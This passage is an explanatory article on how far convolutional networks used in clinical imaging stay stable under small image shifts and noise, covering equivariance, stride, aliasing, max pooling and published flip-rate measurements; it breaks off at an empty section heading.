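# Translation and noise stability of convolutional networks in clinical imaging

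## What convolutional networks compute, and what invariance and stability mean

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that turns an image into one or more numbers by passing small grids of learned weights across it. Hospitals use these networks to flag suspected tumours on scans, grade photographs of the retina, outline organs and sort skin lesions. For an unchanged patient, translation stability describes how much the network's output changes when the image content shifts slightly, and noise stability describes how much it changes when the image becomes grainier.

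Suppose a nurse photographs a mole on a patient's back, then takes a second picture two minutes later in which the mole sits a few millimetres further to the left and the image is slightly grainier. A convolutional network scores the first photograph 0.52 and the second 0.47. The clinic refers every patient who scores above 0.50 to a dermatologist, so only the first photograph leads to a referral. The numbers are invented, but the design of convolutional networks does not rule out such a case. Many people who build and buy these networks have assumed that it does, because of a mathematical property that holds for one part of the network but usually not for the whole.

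Vision transformers, a newer alternative to convolutional networks, cut the image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. The review *Clinical AI in Radiology* still ranks convolutional networks as the most widely used models for visual recognition in radiology, and attributes the limited clinical uptake of transformers to their need for data and computing power. Transformers are also less common in research. In *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 115 of 127 studies used convolutional networks and 25 used transformers, with some using both. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found transformers in only 20 of 213 studies, though they were the fastest-growing group. Counts of papers are only a rough guide to what hospitals have installed.

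### From image to score

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. The first layer of the network slides a filter over it: a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3. At each position the layer multiplies the nine weights by the nine pixel values underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant. In symbols, with X for the image, K for the filter and u for the constant, the output at position (i, j) is

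H[i, j] = u + Σ K[a, b] · X[i + a, j + b],

where the sum runs over the offsets a and b from −1 to 1. This operation is convolution, as the field uses the word. (Mathematicians flip the filter first. Since training picks the weights anyway, the flip makes no difference to what the network can learn.) The grid of outputs H is a feature map. A filter with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right produces large values wherever the image brightens from left to right, so its feature map is a map of such edges.

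The filter uses the same nine weights at every position, which saves a lot of memory. Connecting every pixel of a 1000 × 1000 image to every cell of an equally large feature map takes a trillion weights, while a 3 × 3 filter needs only nine weights and one constant (*From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning). A layer usually holds dozens of filters, each with its own feature map, and the next layer's filters run across the whole stack of maps. Deeper maps therefore respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Training sets the filters' weights, adjusting them step by step until the network's scores fit the labels on a large set of example images.

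A convolutional network applies a non-linearity between convolutions, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without it, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single larger convolution.

Pooling summarises each small window of a feature map by its maximum or average. The stride is the number of positions the window moves between outputs. A 2 × 2 window with stride 2 downsamples the map, producing one value for every four. Convolutional layers with a stride above one also downsample, and many modern networks use them for this. Downsampling reduces computation and lets deeper filters cover more of the image. Pooling also makes the output less sensitive to small shifts. In the example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling*, a single response moves along a row of a 4 × 4 map. When it moves from the first column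 to the second, it stays in the same window and the pooled map does not change. One more step puts it in the next window, and the pooled response moves to the neighbouring cell.

At the end of many networks, global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, so 512 maps become 512 numbers. A dense layer multiplies each number by its own weight and adds the results. A final function then converts the sum into the score, a number between 0 and 1.

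To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose an operating threshold, the score above which the model reports a finding. A lower threshold detects more disease but causes more false alarms. Developers often summarise a model without a threshold, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. An AUROC of 0.95 means that the model ranks 95% of such pairs correctly. AUROC compares different people, typically with one image each, so it does not measure how much a score changes between images of the same person. A model can have an excellent AUROC even if its scores for two photographs of the same mole differ by 0.05.

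### Equivariance, invariance and stability

Write x for an image, T for an operation that shifts its content, and f for whatever the network, or some part of it, computes. The function f is equivariant if

f(Tx) = T f(x),

so that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. It is invariant if

f(Tx) = f(x),

so that shifting the input does not change the output at all. An equivariant function preserves the information about where a pattern is, and an invariant one throws it away.

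A five-pixel strip can illustrate both equivariance and invariance. If everything beyond the ends counts as zero, applying the filter (1, 2, 1) to the strip (0, 0, 4, 0, 0) gives the feature map (0, 4, 8, 4, 0). Shifting the input one place to the right, to (0, 0, 0, 4, 0), changes the feature map to (0, 0, 4, 8, 4), which is the old map moved one place to the right. The convolution is therefore equivariant to this shift, but it is not invariant, since four of the five values have changed. The map's average and maximum are invariant, remaining at 3.2 and 8.

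The general argument has the same shape. Because the filter has the same weights everywhere, a convolution h satisfies h(Tx) = T h(x). ReLU treats each value separately, so it moves along with the shift, and a stack of any number of convolutions and ReLUs is still equivariant. Let g be the global average. It does not depend on the order of the positions, so

g(h(Tx)) = g(T h(x)) = g(h(x)),

and the dense layer receives exactly the same numbers as before. On a grid whose opposite edges join up, so that pixels leaving on one side reappear on the other (a circular shift), the equality is exact; Geometric Deep Learning, a text on symmetry in neural networks, derives the equivariance step from the fact that convolutions on such a grid commute with one another.

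Dive into Deep Learning proves the converse, that convolution is the only linear layer on an unbounded grid that is equivariant to every shift. This helps explain why designers favor it. When an image has one bright pixel, the layer's response shows all the weights attached to that pixel. If the pixel moves, an equivariant layer must produce the same response, shifted by the same amount. Every location must therefore have the same weights, which makes the layer a convolution.

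Stability is a different requirement, and it concerns any small change, of which noise is the main example. Write η for the change and ‖η‖ for its size, usually the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Then f is stable with constant L if

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖η‖

for every image x and every change η. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which f can magnify a change. For the filter (1, 2, 1), on a strip with its ends joined, it is 4: brightening every pixel by 1 raises every output by 4. A change that alternates between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, on a strip of even length, cancels out completely. The constant has to cover the worst direction, and ordinary noise may do far less damage than it allows, which is one reason why bounds on L for whole networks need careful reading.

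The inequality also implies that, if f is the score, a disturbance η cannot change the decision as long as L‖η‖ is smaller than the margin, which is the distance between the score and the threshold. The mole at 0.52 has a margin of 0.02. A mole at 0.90 has a margin of 0.40, so its decision is guaranteed to withstand disturbances twenty times as large. The same network can therefore be stable for most patients but unreliable for the few whose scores are close to the threshold.

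A small L mostly does not protect against shifts, because a shift is a large change when measured pixel by pixel. Moving the bright pixel in the strip by one place adds (0, 0, −4, 4, 0) to the image. The size of that change is about 5.7, while the size of the whole image is only 4. Invariance to shifts also gives no protection against noise, so the two properties need separate tests.

### Where the belief in built-in invariance came from

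The belief that these networks are unaffected by shifts in position is older than the name "convolutional network". Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, described a layered network for position-independent pattern recognition, modelled on Hubel and Wiesel's account of the visual cortex. The network alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells. S-cells detect features, and all the S-cells in one plane have the same input weights at different positions (weight sharing). Each C-cell responds strongly if at least one S-cell in a neighbouring group does, so it can keep responding when a pattern moves a little. Each C-cell in the last layer covers the whole input. Fukushima writes in the abstract that the response of these final cells is "not affected by the pattern's position at all", but in the introduction describes it more cautiously as "little affected". The cells also become sparser from layer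 to layer, so downsampling was part of the design from the beginning.

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes LeNet-5, a network that read handwritten digits and was used in commercial cheque readers. The paper makes the well-known claim that in convolutional networks "shift invariance is automatically obtained" by repeating the same weights across space. A page later, it describes the property more accurately: if the input shifts, the feature map shifts by the same amount and is otherwise unchanged. This is equivariance, though the paper does not use the word. The paper also claims to ensure only "some degree" of invariance, and attributes part of this to subsampling, because a coarser map records positions less precisely.

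The claim caused little trouble in that setting because the digits reached LeNet-5 roughly centred and scaled to a standard size. Even so, LeCun noted in *Shift Invariance*, a demonstration page for LeNet-5, that the network no longer recognises a "4" moved too far down.

Textbooks have repeated the claim of translation invariance in stronger and weaker forms. The chapter *Convolutional Networks*, from the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, says only that pooling makes the representation "approximately invariant to small translations", meaning that most of the pooled values stay the same. Some of the confusion comes from inconsistent terminology. The current edition of *Dive into Deep Learning* calls the behaviour of the early layers equivariance, whereas another edition calls the same property "translation invariance".

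Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, collected statements of the strong version, including a 2018 statement by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that convolution makes networks capture translational invariance innately. They argued that people make this claim because they confuse equivariance with invariance, and because they confuse what a network has learned from examples at many positions with what its architecture guarantees. The second confusion seems more dangerous for a hospital, because a network that learned its tolerance from data may lack it where it had few training examples.

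### What the argument leaves out

The step from equivariance to invariance is valid if the grid has no edges, every layer has a stride of one, and the network ends with global pooling. Real networks routinely violate these assumptions.

Stride is the easiest to check on the five-pixel strip. A stride of two keeps only the first, third and fifth values of the feature map, which are (0, 8, 0) before the shift and (0, 4, 4) after it. A later filter that responds only to values above 5 would respond before the shift but not after it. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, the invariance of a network with strides is exact only for shifts by a multiple of the product of all the strides. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Mouton, Myburgh and Davel, 2021) accordingly lists as a second misconception the belief that modern networks are at least equivariant, if not invariant.

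Borders also break translation invariance. If the bright pixel moves to the last place in the strip, part of the response falls off the end. The feature map becomes (0, 0, 0, 4, 8), and its average drops from 3.2 to 2.4. Some networks also have no global pooling. LeNet-5 fed its last feature maps into layers with a separate weight for every position, and nothing in such a layer forces it to treat two positions the same way.

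### Where shifts and noise arise in a clinic

Shifts are very common in clinical images. A patient may stand a centimetre further to the left at the X-ray detector or breathe in less deeply. A hand-held camera points at a slightly different spot each time, and software that crops the region around a lesion may place the frame a few pixels differently. These are all crop shifts, in which some content leaves at one edge and new content, such as more skin, a shoulder or a ruler, enters at the other. Theorems about circular shifts don't cover this new content. Resizing can also turn a whole-pixel shift into a fractional one, which changes the pixel values as well as moving them. For example, if software reduces a photograph 3000 pixels wide to the 224 pixels that many networks accept, each pixel of the small image covers the width of about 13 original pixels, so a five-pixel shift caused by hand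 tremor becomes a shift of less than half a pixel.

X-ray images are noisy partly because the detector counts photons. A count of N photons varies randomly by about √N, so cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the noise relative to the signal. In CT, the operator chooses a reconstruction kernel, which sets the balance between sharpness and noise when the scanner computes the image, and two hospitals may use different kernels for the same patient. Cameras produce more grain in poor light. JPEG compression adds errors that are not random. It rounds off detail in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, so a mole that moves by one pixel is divided differently among the blocks and has different errors. The nurse's second photograph would have differed from the first in several of these ways.

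## How often a small shift changes the prediction

The mole's score fell from 0.52 to 0.47 between the nurse's two photographs, so the second did not lead to a referral. Researchers have mainly used ordinary photographs to measure how often a small shift changes a prediction, because large labelled collections of these photographs and networks already trained on them are easy to obtain. Most studies use ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, such as breeds of terrier. The published figures range from about 2% to more than 50%, largely because the studies count different things.

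### The measures

Write f(x) for the class that a network predicts for the image x, T_d x for the same image shifted by d, and D for the set of allowed shifts. D might contain the eight ways to move an image by one pixel horizontally, vertically or diagonally. Consistency is the share of predictions that survive a random shift from D:

consistency = average over x and d of [f(T_d x) = f(x)],

where the bracket equals 1 if the two classes agree and 0 if they differ. The flip rate is one minus this number. Robustness to the worst shift is stricter:

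worst-shift robustness = average over x of the minimum over d of [f(T_d x) = f(x)].

Here an image counts only if its class survives every shift in D.

Worst-shift robustness can never exceed consistency, because the minimum of a list cannot exceed its average. Suppose 90 of 100 images never change class, and each of the other ten changes on two of the eight shifts. Then 20 of the 800 predictions change, so consistency is 97.5%, but worst-shift robustness is 90%. The two are equal only if every image changes either on all the shifts or on none. Adding shifts to D can lower worst-shift robustness but never raise it. Hospital staff don't deliberately choose the worst shift, so consistency is the better guide to how often a retake would change the prediction, while worst-shift robustness is a guide to how many patients have a result that depends on the framing.

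Both measures ignore how far the score moved. Mean absolute change fills that gap. If c is the top class for the original image and p_c its probability, then

mean absolute change = average over x and d of |p_c(T_d x) − p_c(x)|.

The mole contributes one flip and an absolute change of 0.05. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kauderer-Abrams, 2018) used a related measure on small networks that read handwritten digits. It is the distance between the full list of class scores for the original image and the list for the shifted image, scaled so that 1 is the typical distance between images of different classes.

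Measuring consistency doesn't require knowing the correct class. A network that assigns every image to the same class has perfect consistency, so the figures mean little without accuracy. Some studies combine the two by reporting accuracy at the worst shift, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly in every position. Studies also differ in which images they compare. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) compares two randomly shifted copies of an image, whereas the formulas above compare a shifted copy with the original.

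### Changes of a single pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, showed 1,000 random ImageNet images to each of six ready-trained networks. Three came from the software library Keras (VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2) and three from PyTorch (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121). Each image appeared as a pair whose members differed by one pixel, and the experimenters made the pairs in four ways:

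- They cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to 224 × 224 pixels, and then moved the square by one pixel diagonally.
- They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels long, placed it at random on a black 224 × 224 canvas, and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the canvas with colours averaged from the nearest parts of the photograph.
- They left the small photograph where it was on the black canvas and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

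People could not see the difference within any of these pairs. In the PyTorch networks, the top class changed for 6% to 7% of the images with cropping and for 18% to 20% with the black frame and a one-pixel move. The Keras networks varied more. With VGG16, the top class changed for 5% of the crops and 11% of the framed images, and with ResNet50 for 14% and 29%. The figure of nearly 30% often quoted from this work therefore comes from framed images. Two versions of ResNet50 with the same basic design differed by a factor of more than two on the crops.

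Some of these flips could be harmless near-ties, in which the network gives two kinds of terrier almost equal probability and a small shift reverses their order. Azulay and Weiss reported the mean absolute change in probability partly to check this. For the PyTorch ResNet50, it was 4 percentage points on crops and 8.6 on framed images, averaged over all images, including those whose probabilities barely changed. Averages that large make it unlikely that near-ties explain all the flips.

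A more serious objection is that the test is unfair because these networks are not trained on shrunken photographs in black frames. Azulay and Weiss replied by distinguishing full from partial invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same answer for any pattern and its shifted copy, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns that resemble its training images. If the architecture made the network fully invariant, an unfamiliar frame would make no difference.

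They supported this with two further experiments. In the first, they varied the size of the framed photograph. When it nearly filled the canvas, as in training, a one-pixel change altered the prediction about 10% of the time. When the photograph was only 100 pixels in size, this rose to about 30% for the more modern networks. In the second, they used crops without frames and sorted the images by their similarity to the ten closest training images. The share of predictions that changed was close to zero for the most similar images and approached 30% for the least similar.

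I think of the second experiment as the stronger reply, since it involves no artificial frame.

This also limits how widely the 30% figure applies, because the networks were already fairly stable on photographs like those in the training set. A hospital's flip rate will therefore depend on how closely its patients' images resemble the developer's training images.

### Searching for the worst shift

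In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured how accurate a network is when an adversary chooses how to move the image. They allowed shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction and rotations of up to 30°. For each image they tried every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 in all.

The ImageNet network, a ResNet-50, classified 76.0% of untouched images correctly. Accuracy fell to 63.4% after one random shift and rotation, and to 31.4% at the worst of the 775 combinations. With shifts alone, it was 73.2% after a random shift and 60.4% at the worst of 25 positions. Trying ten random combinations of shift and rotation and keeping the worst lowered accuracy to 47.8%, and this required no knowledge of the network's weights.

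Lost image content cannot be the main reason that small shifts cause errors. Moving a photograph by a tenth of its width can push part of the object out of view, so Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with a black margin wide enough to keep everything in view. Accuracy at the worst shift was even lower than without the margin, at 28.0%, compared with 73.6% for unshifted images.

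They also tested networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes chosen to mislead a model. On handwritten digits, such a network classified only 34.1% of images correctly at the worst shift, compared with 89.8% for an ordinary network. Resistance to small pixel changes gave no protection against shifts, as the definitions in the previous section suggest.

These experiments matter mostly as history. A rotation of 30° is obvious to anyone looking at the picture, and the networks are old.

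### Later models under realistic shifts

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested newer models with crop shifts, which imitate a slight turn of the camera. They resized each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels, cut out a 224 × 224 window and moved the window. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays inside every possible window.

The models included ResNet50, two sizes of the more recent convolutional network ConvNeXt, and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on a very large image collection. The table gives the share of images whose result changes, converted from Shifman and Weiss's consistency and robustness figures.

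| Model | Accuracy | Class changes, random 1-pixel shift | Class changes, worst 1-pixel shift | Class changes, worst shift up to 9 pixels | Nearest neighbour changes, worst 1-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T (small) | 78.3% | 3.9% | 10.2% | 24.8% | 40.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L (large) | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 14.4% | 34.4% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% | 37.6% |

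The last column measures changes in the network's representation, the list of several hundred or more numbers that it computes just before choosing a class. Shifman and Weiss used this list to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, then checked whether a shifted copy retrieved the same picture. With DINOv2, at least one one-pixel shift changed the retrieved picture for nearly 40% of the images, but the predicted class changed for only about 7%. Quoting the first figure as the second would overstate how often predictions change by a factor of almost six.

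The gap makes sense because the retrieval test is very demanding. Among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, several may be almost equally similar to the one in question, so a tiny change in the representation is enough to swap first and second place. Boundaries between classes are usually further away. A hospital that buys a finished classifier should care about the figure for the class or the score, while one that builds its own tools on a general-purpose model, or uses it to retrieve similar past cases, depends on the representation directly.

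The random and worst-shift columns also show that the changes are concentrated in certain images. If the one-pixel shifts are to the eight neighbouring positions, ResNet50's prediction for an image that changes class under any shift changes, on average, under about three of the eight.

### Whether scale has closed the gap

Larger and more accurate models are generally more stable, but measurements up to 2026 still find changed predictions in all the standard models tested. The large ConvNeXt had about half the flip rate of the small one. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly the outputs of hundreds of pretrained models depart from equivariance as the image begins to move. This method also captures effects of fractional shifts that whole-pixel tests miss. Larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant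 whatever their architecture, and transformers were often more equivariant than convolutional networks.

Size alone does not buy much, however. Zhang found that going from ResNet50 to ResNet101, with twice the layers, raised consistency by only 0.6 percentage points. Nor does a huge training set guarantee stability. OpenCLIP, which learned from two billion pairs of images and captions, changed class at the worst one-pixel shift for 14.6% of the images in Shifman and Weiss's test, slightly more than ResNet50. (The comparison is rough, because OpenCLIP assigned classes by looking up similar images rather than with a trained classifier.)

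Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, measured XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers. The small version predicted the same class after 91.4% of random circular shifts, and an even smaller version did so after 83.7%. Under the worst circular shift of up to six pixels in each direction, the small version's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9%, and the smaller one's fell from 70.4% to 50.9%. Circular shifts leave an unnatural seam where opposite edges meet, so Michaeli and Soudry also tested several models with crop shifts. The plain vision transformer deteriorated most, although it had three times as many parameters as any of the others.

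However, *What DINO saw* (2026) reports a test in which a shift had little effect. The test used DINOv2's features to outline objects, and a circular shift lowered the average overlap with the correct outlines only from 0.762 to 0.760.

 

This result suggests that the damage to overall performance can be very small, but it is compatible with the flips above, because an average can stay the same while results on some images improve and others worsen. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) instead examined individual image locations while shifting the grid that the transformer uses to divide the image into patches. The features varied with the grid's position, though less in DINOv3 (a variance of 0.000082) than in its predecessor DINOv2 (0.000140).

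Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, are the largest systems with published shift tests. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) reports the effect of circular shifts of up to 16 pixels left or right. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed its answer on 8% of the shifts, and at least one shift changed the answer for 19% of the images. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%. The questions came from a benchmark designed to be hard for such models, which probably raises the numbers. Both models have since had several successors.

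Tests of newer open models in 2026 used related image changes rather than pure shifts. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models on 49 types of image change. Resampling and geometric distortion lowered accuracy the most, by up to 34 percentage points, and larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones.

Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, studied a cause of changed predictions that lies partly outside the trained network. Many vision-language models first divide an image into tiles or patches, and the number depends on the image's dimensions, so making an image one pixel taller or wider can change the whole arrangement. Across seven models, one-pixel resizes that changed the arrangement also changed whether the answer was right more often than one-pixel resizes that did not, by an average of 5.6 percentage points.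 The difference was 3.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 5.2 points for the 32-billion-parameter version.

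## How downsampling breaks translation invariance

Downsampling is the best-understood reason why a one-pixel shift can change a prediction. A layer with a stride always keeps the same positions of its feature map, so shifting the image changes the content at those positions.

Azulay and Weiss illustrate this with a part detector, a filter that responds to one piece of an object, such as a dog's eye. Suppose the detector outputs 1 when the eye is exactly at the centre of its window and 0 otherwise. On a row of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, an eye at position 4 gives the feature map (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). A stride of 2 keeps positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, which leaves (0, 0, 1, 0), with a sum of 1. If the eye moves one pixel to position 5, the stride leaves (0, 0, 0, 0), with a sum of 0. If it moves another pixel to position 6, the sum returns to 1. Global average pooling divides this sum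 by the number of positions and passes the result to the dense layer, which therefore receives evidence of the eye only when the eye is at an even position.

The size of the jump follows from a simple formula. Let S be the sum of all the values in the full-resolution map, and let A be the alternating sum, which adds the values at even positions and subtracts those at odd positions. Then

sum over even positions = (S + A)/2,

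sum over odd positions = (S − A)/2.

A one-pixel shift swaps the two, so the pooled sum changes by the size of A. For the eye detector, S and A are both 1, which gives the sums 1 and 0. The filter (1, 2, 1) from the first section gave the feature map (0, 4, 8, 4, 0), so S is 16 and A is 0, and with a stride of 2 the sum is 8 both before and after the shift. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, derive the same formula in terms of frequencies, where A is the strength of the finest pattern a grid can hold, which alternates from pixel to pixel.

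### The sampling theorem and aliasing

Any row of pixel values is a sum of waves of different lengths. Gradual changes in brightness need only long waves, while edges and isolated dots also need short ones. By the sampling theorem, regularly spaced samples determine a signal completely if there are more than two samples for every cycle of its shortest wave. A stride of 2 keeps every second value, so every wave in the feature map has to be longer than four pixels to meet this condition.

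When a layer samples too coarsely, shorter waves turn into longer waves that were never in the signal, which is called aliasing. For example, a wave with three cycles in every eight pixels has the repeating values 1, 0, −1, 0 at every second pixel. A wave with one cycle in every eight pixels has the same values there, so later layers cannot distinguish the two. Zhang compares this to films in which wheels seem to turn backwards because the camera takes too few frames per second.

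When an image shifts, an aliased component such as the false wave moves by the wrong amount and sometimes in the wrong direction, as Gruver and colleagues point out. In the example, moving the true wave one pixel to the right moves the false one three pixels to the left. A later filter that compares the positions of two patterns can therefore receive a different arrangement, even though the image has only moved.

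*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) describes the same problem in medical diagnostic networks, where downsampling mixes fine detail into the coarser part of the signal unless a filter removes that detail first.

### When the pooled value survives

A layer with a stride greater than one cannot be exactly translation-equivariant. With a stride of 2, a one-pixel shift of the input should move the output map by half a cell, but the map can only shift by whole cells. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates this with max pooling over pairs of neighbours. For the input 0, 1, 2, 3, …, the pooled map is (1, 3, 5, …) before a one-pixel shift and (2, 4, 6, …) after it, and no whole-cell shift turns one into the other.

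The ramp is a fairly harmless case because the new values lie halfway between the old ones, so interpolating the old values would give exactly the new ones. In the eye detector example, the sampled values are all zeros, so the eye cannot be recovered from them.

Azulay and Weiss use a condition that separates the two cases, extending work on image transforms that Simoncelli and colleagues published in 1992. Write r(x) for the detector's response at position x of the full-resolution map, and x_i for the positions that the stride keeps. The response is shiftable if interpolation from the kept values recovers it everywhere:

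r(x) = Σ_i B(x − x_i) · r(x_i),

where B is a fixed interpolation curve that says how much each kept value contributes at a given distance. By the sampling theorem, this is possible when r contains no waves too short for the stride.

Global pooling of a shiftable response is invariant, and the proof takes only a few lines. Add up both sides over all positions x and change the order of the sums:

Σ_x r(x) = Σ_i r(x_i) · Σ_x B(x − x_i) = K · Σ_i r(x_i).

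K is the sum of the interpolation curve, which is the same for every kept position. The sum over the kept positions is therefore the sum over all positions divided by K. When the image moves, the full-resolution map moves with it and its sum stays the same, so the sum over the kept positions also stays the same. This holds if we ignore the borders of the image.

The proof shows only that the total stays the same under a shift. The individual values still change with every shift, which will matter once a ReLU follows. The total can also stay the same under a weaker condition than shiftability. At a stride of 2, it is enough for the map's alternating sum to be zero. The map (0, 4, 8, 4, 0) meets this condition, although it contains some waves shorter than four pixels and so is not strictly shiftable.

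Azulay and Weiss also extend the result to images whose parts move by different amounts, provided that each detector's window stays within one part. A detector that fires at only one position produces a feature map full of short waves, so in practice a detector is more likely to be shiftable if it also responds, more weakly, at neighbouring positions.

Sundaramoorthi and Wang (2019), in *Translation Insensitive CNNs*, prove a weaker guarantee for smooth filters. If F is the pooled output and T_s shifts the image by s pixels, then

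|F(T_s x) − F(x)| ≤ C|s|,

even if the layer has a stride. A small shift can then cause only a limited change. The constant C in their proof grows with the number of pixels in the feature map, however, so for a large image the limit may be too loose to be of much use.

Aliasing also affects how a layer responds to noise. Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, study the two constants a and b for which

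a‖x‖² ≤ ‖Θx‖² ≤ b‖x‖²

holds for every input x, where Θ stands for all the filters of one strided layer together, before any ReLU. The square root of the smallest possible b is the layer's Lipschitz constant. They prove that the layer preserves the size of every input, up to a common factor, exactly when its filters together respond equally to all frequencies and the aliasing terms cancel.

That cancellation does not make the pooled output invariant. Suppose one filter copies the even pixels and a second copies the odd ones. Together they keep every pixel, and a and b are both 1. But a single bright pixel gives the pooled values (1, 0) at an even position and (0, 1) at an odd one, and the dense layer may weight the two filters very differently.

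### Several strides in a row

Shifting an image by two pixels shifts the output of a single stride-2 layer by exactly one cell and leaves it otherwise unchanged. If a second stride-2 layer follows, a one-cell shift is only half its stride, so the image has to shift by four pixels to move the second layer's output by a whole cell. Each further stride-2 layer doubles this distance, so exact invariance holds only for shifts that are multiples of the total stride, which is the product of all the strides.

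ResNet-18, a common small network, has five stride-2 steps when it processes photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, and its last feature map is 7 × 7. The total stride is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. The horizontal and the vertical shift both have to be multiples of 32, so the guarantee covers

1/32 × 1/32 = 1/1,024

of all whole-pixel shifts. Counting grids gives the same number. In two dimensions a stride-2 layer could keep any of four grids of positions, and it always keeps the same one. Five such layers could combine their grids in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways. For InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks in their tests, Azulay and Weiss put the total stride at 60, so exact invariance covers only one shift in 3,600.

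These fractions are the share of shifts for which the architecture guarantees the same answer, not the probability that an answer changes. Most predictions stay the same after a one-pixel shift, which the guarantee does not cover, because the feature maps are often fairly smooth and most images are not close to a boundary between classes. The guarantee is still nearly useless in a clinic, because small differences in framing rarely move the image by exactly 32 pixels and, after resizing, seldom move it by a whole number of pixels.

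Zhang measured the loss of translation invariance layer by layer in a 13-layer VGG-type network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. The shifts were circular, so image borders did not affect the results. For every possible shift, Zhang compared the feature map of the shifted image with the shifted feature map of the original. The two matched perfectly in every layer before the first downsampling step. After that step, they matched perfectly only for shifts by an even number of pixels, and the interval between such shifts doubled with each of the four later steps. After the last step, the total stride equals the width of the image, so a perfect match is guaranteed only for a shift of zero.

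### Why max pooling does not solve the problem

Max pooling helps with a single isolated response. A max-pooling layer with a window and stride of 2 is equivalent to taking the maximum of the neighbouring pair at every position and then keeping every second result. The first step is equivariant and widens a single 1 into two neighbouring 1s. One is at an even position and the other at an odd position, so the second step always keeps exactly one of them, and the pooled sum no longer depends on the position of the eye.

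Max pooling makes other patterns less stable. Zhang's example is the row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Max pooling turns it into (0, 1, 0, 1), but after a one-pixel circular shift the result is (1, 1, 1, 1), so the average doubles from 0.5 to 1. Taking the maximum widens each block of two 1s to three, and a stride of 2 then keeps either one or two of them. Without the maximum, a stride of 2 would keep exactly one 1 from each block, whatever the shift. For well-separated blocks, then, max pooling removes the average's dependence on shift if their width is odd and introduces it if their width is even.

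Real filters produce more complicated responses than blocks of ones. *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (Leterme, Polisano and colleagues, 2023) works out when max pooling in a network's first layer is nearly shift invariant. After training on photographs, many first-layer filters look like small patches of parallel stripes. When such a filter passes over a matching texture, its output rises and falls like a wave, so a small shift of the image can turn a crest into a trough at a given position.

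The strength of the wave changes much more slowly than the wave itself. One way to compute it is to add a second filter, with its stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and take the square root of the sum of the two squared outputs. Leterme and colleagues prove that small shifts barely change this quantity, called the complex modulus. Standard networks do not compute it, but max pooling can approximate it. If the pooling window contains a crest, the maximum is close to the wave's full strength wherever the crest lies in the window. The window must be large enough to contain a crest but small enough that the strength hardly varies within it.

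A pooling window contains only a few points, usually 3 × 3, and all of them may miss the crests. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, applies its first filters with a stride of 4, so neighbouring points in the pooling window lie four pixels apart in the image. If the filter's stripes repeat every four pixels, all nine points fall on the same part of the wave and have nearly equal values. Their maximum is therefore close to any single value, and it still rises and falls as the image shifts. With a first stride of 2, as in ResNet, the problem is worst for stripes that repeat every two pixels.

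Leterme and colleagues tested the prediction on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, shifting each horizontally by one pixel. They used mathematically designed stripe filters that covered the range of frequencies and directions, with 32 filters for a stride of 2 and 128 for a stride of 4. The complex modulus was nearly invariant for all of them. Max pooling was nearly invariant for many filters but unstable around the frequencies the theory had predicted. The result explains why max pooling helps in some networks and not in others, but only for the first layer. The theory also doesn't cover filters that respond to gradual changes in brightness.

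### What ReLU adds

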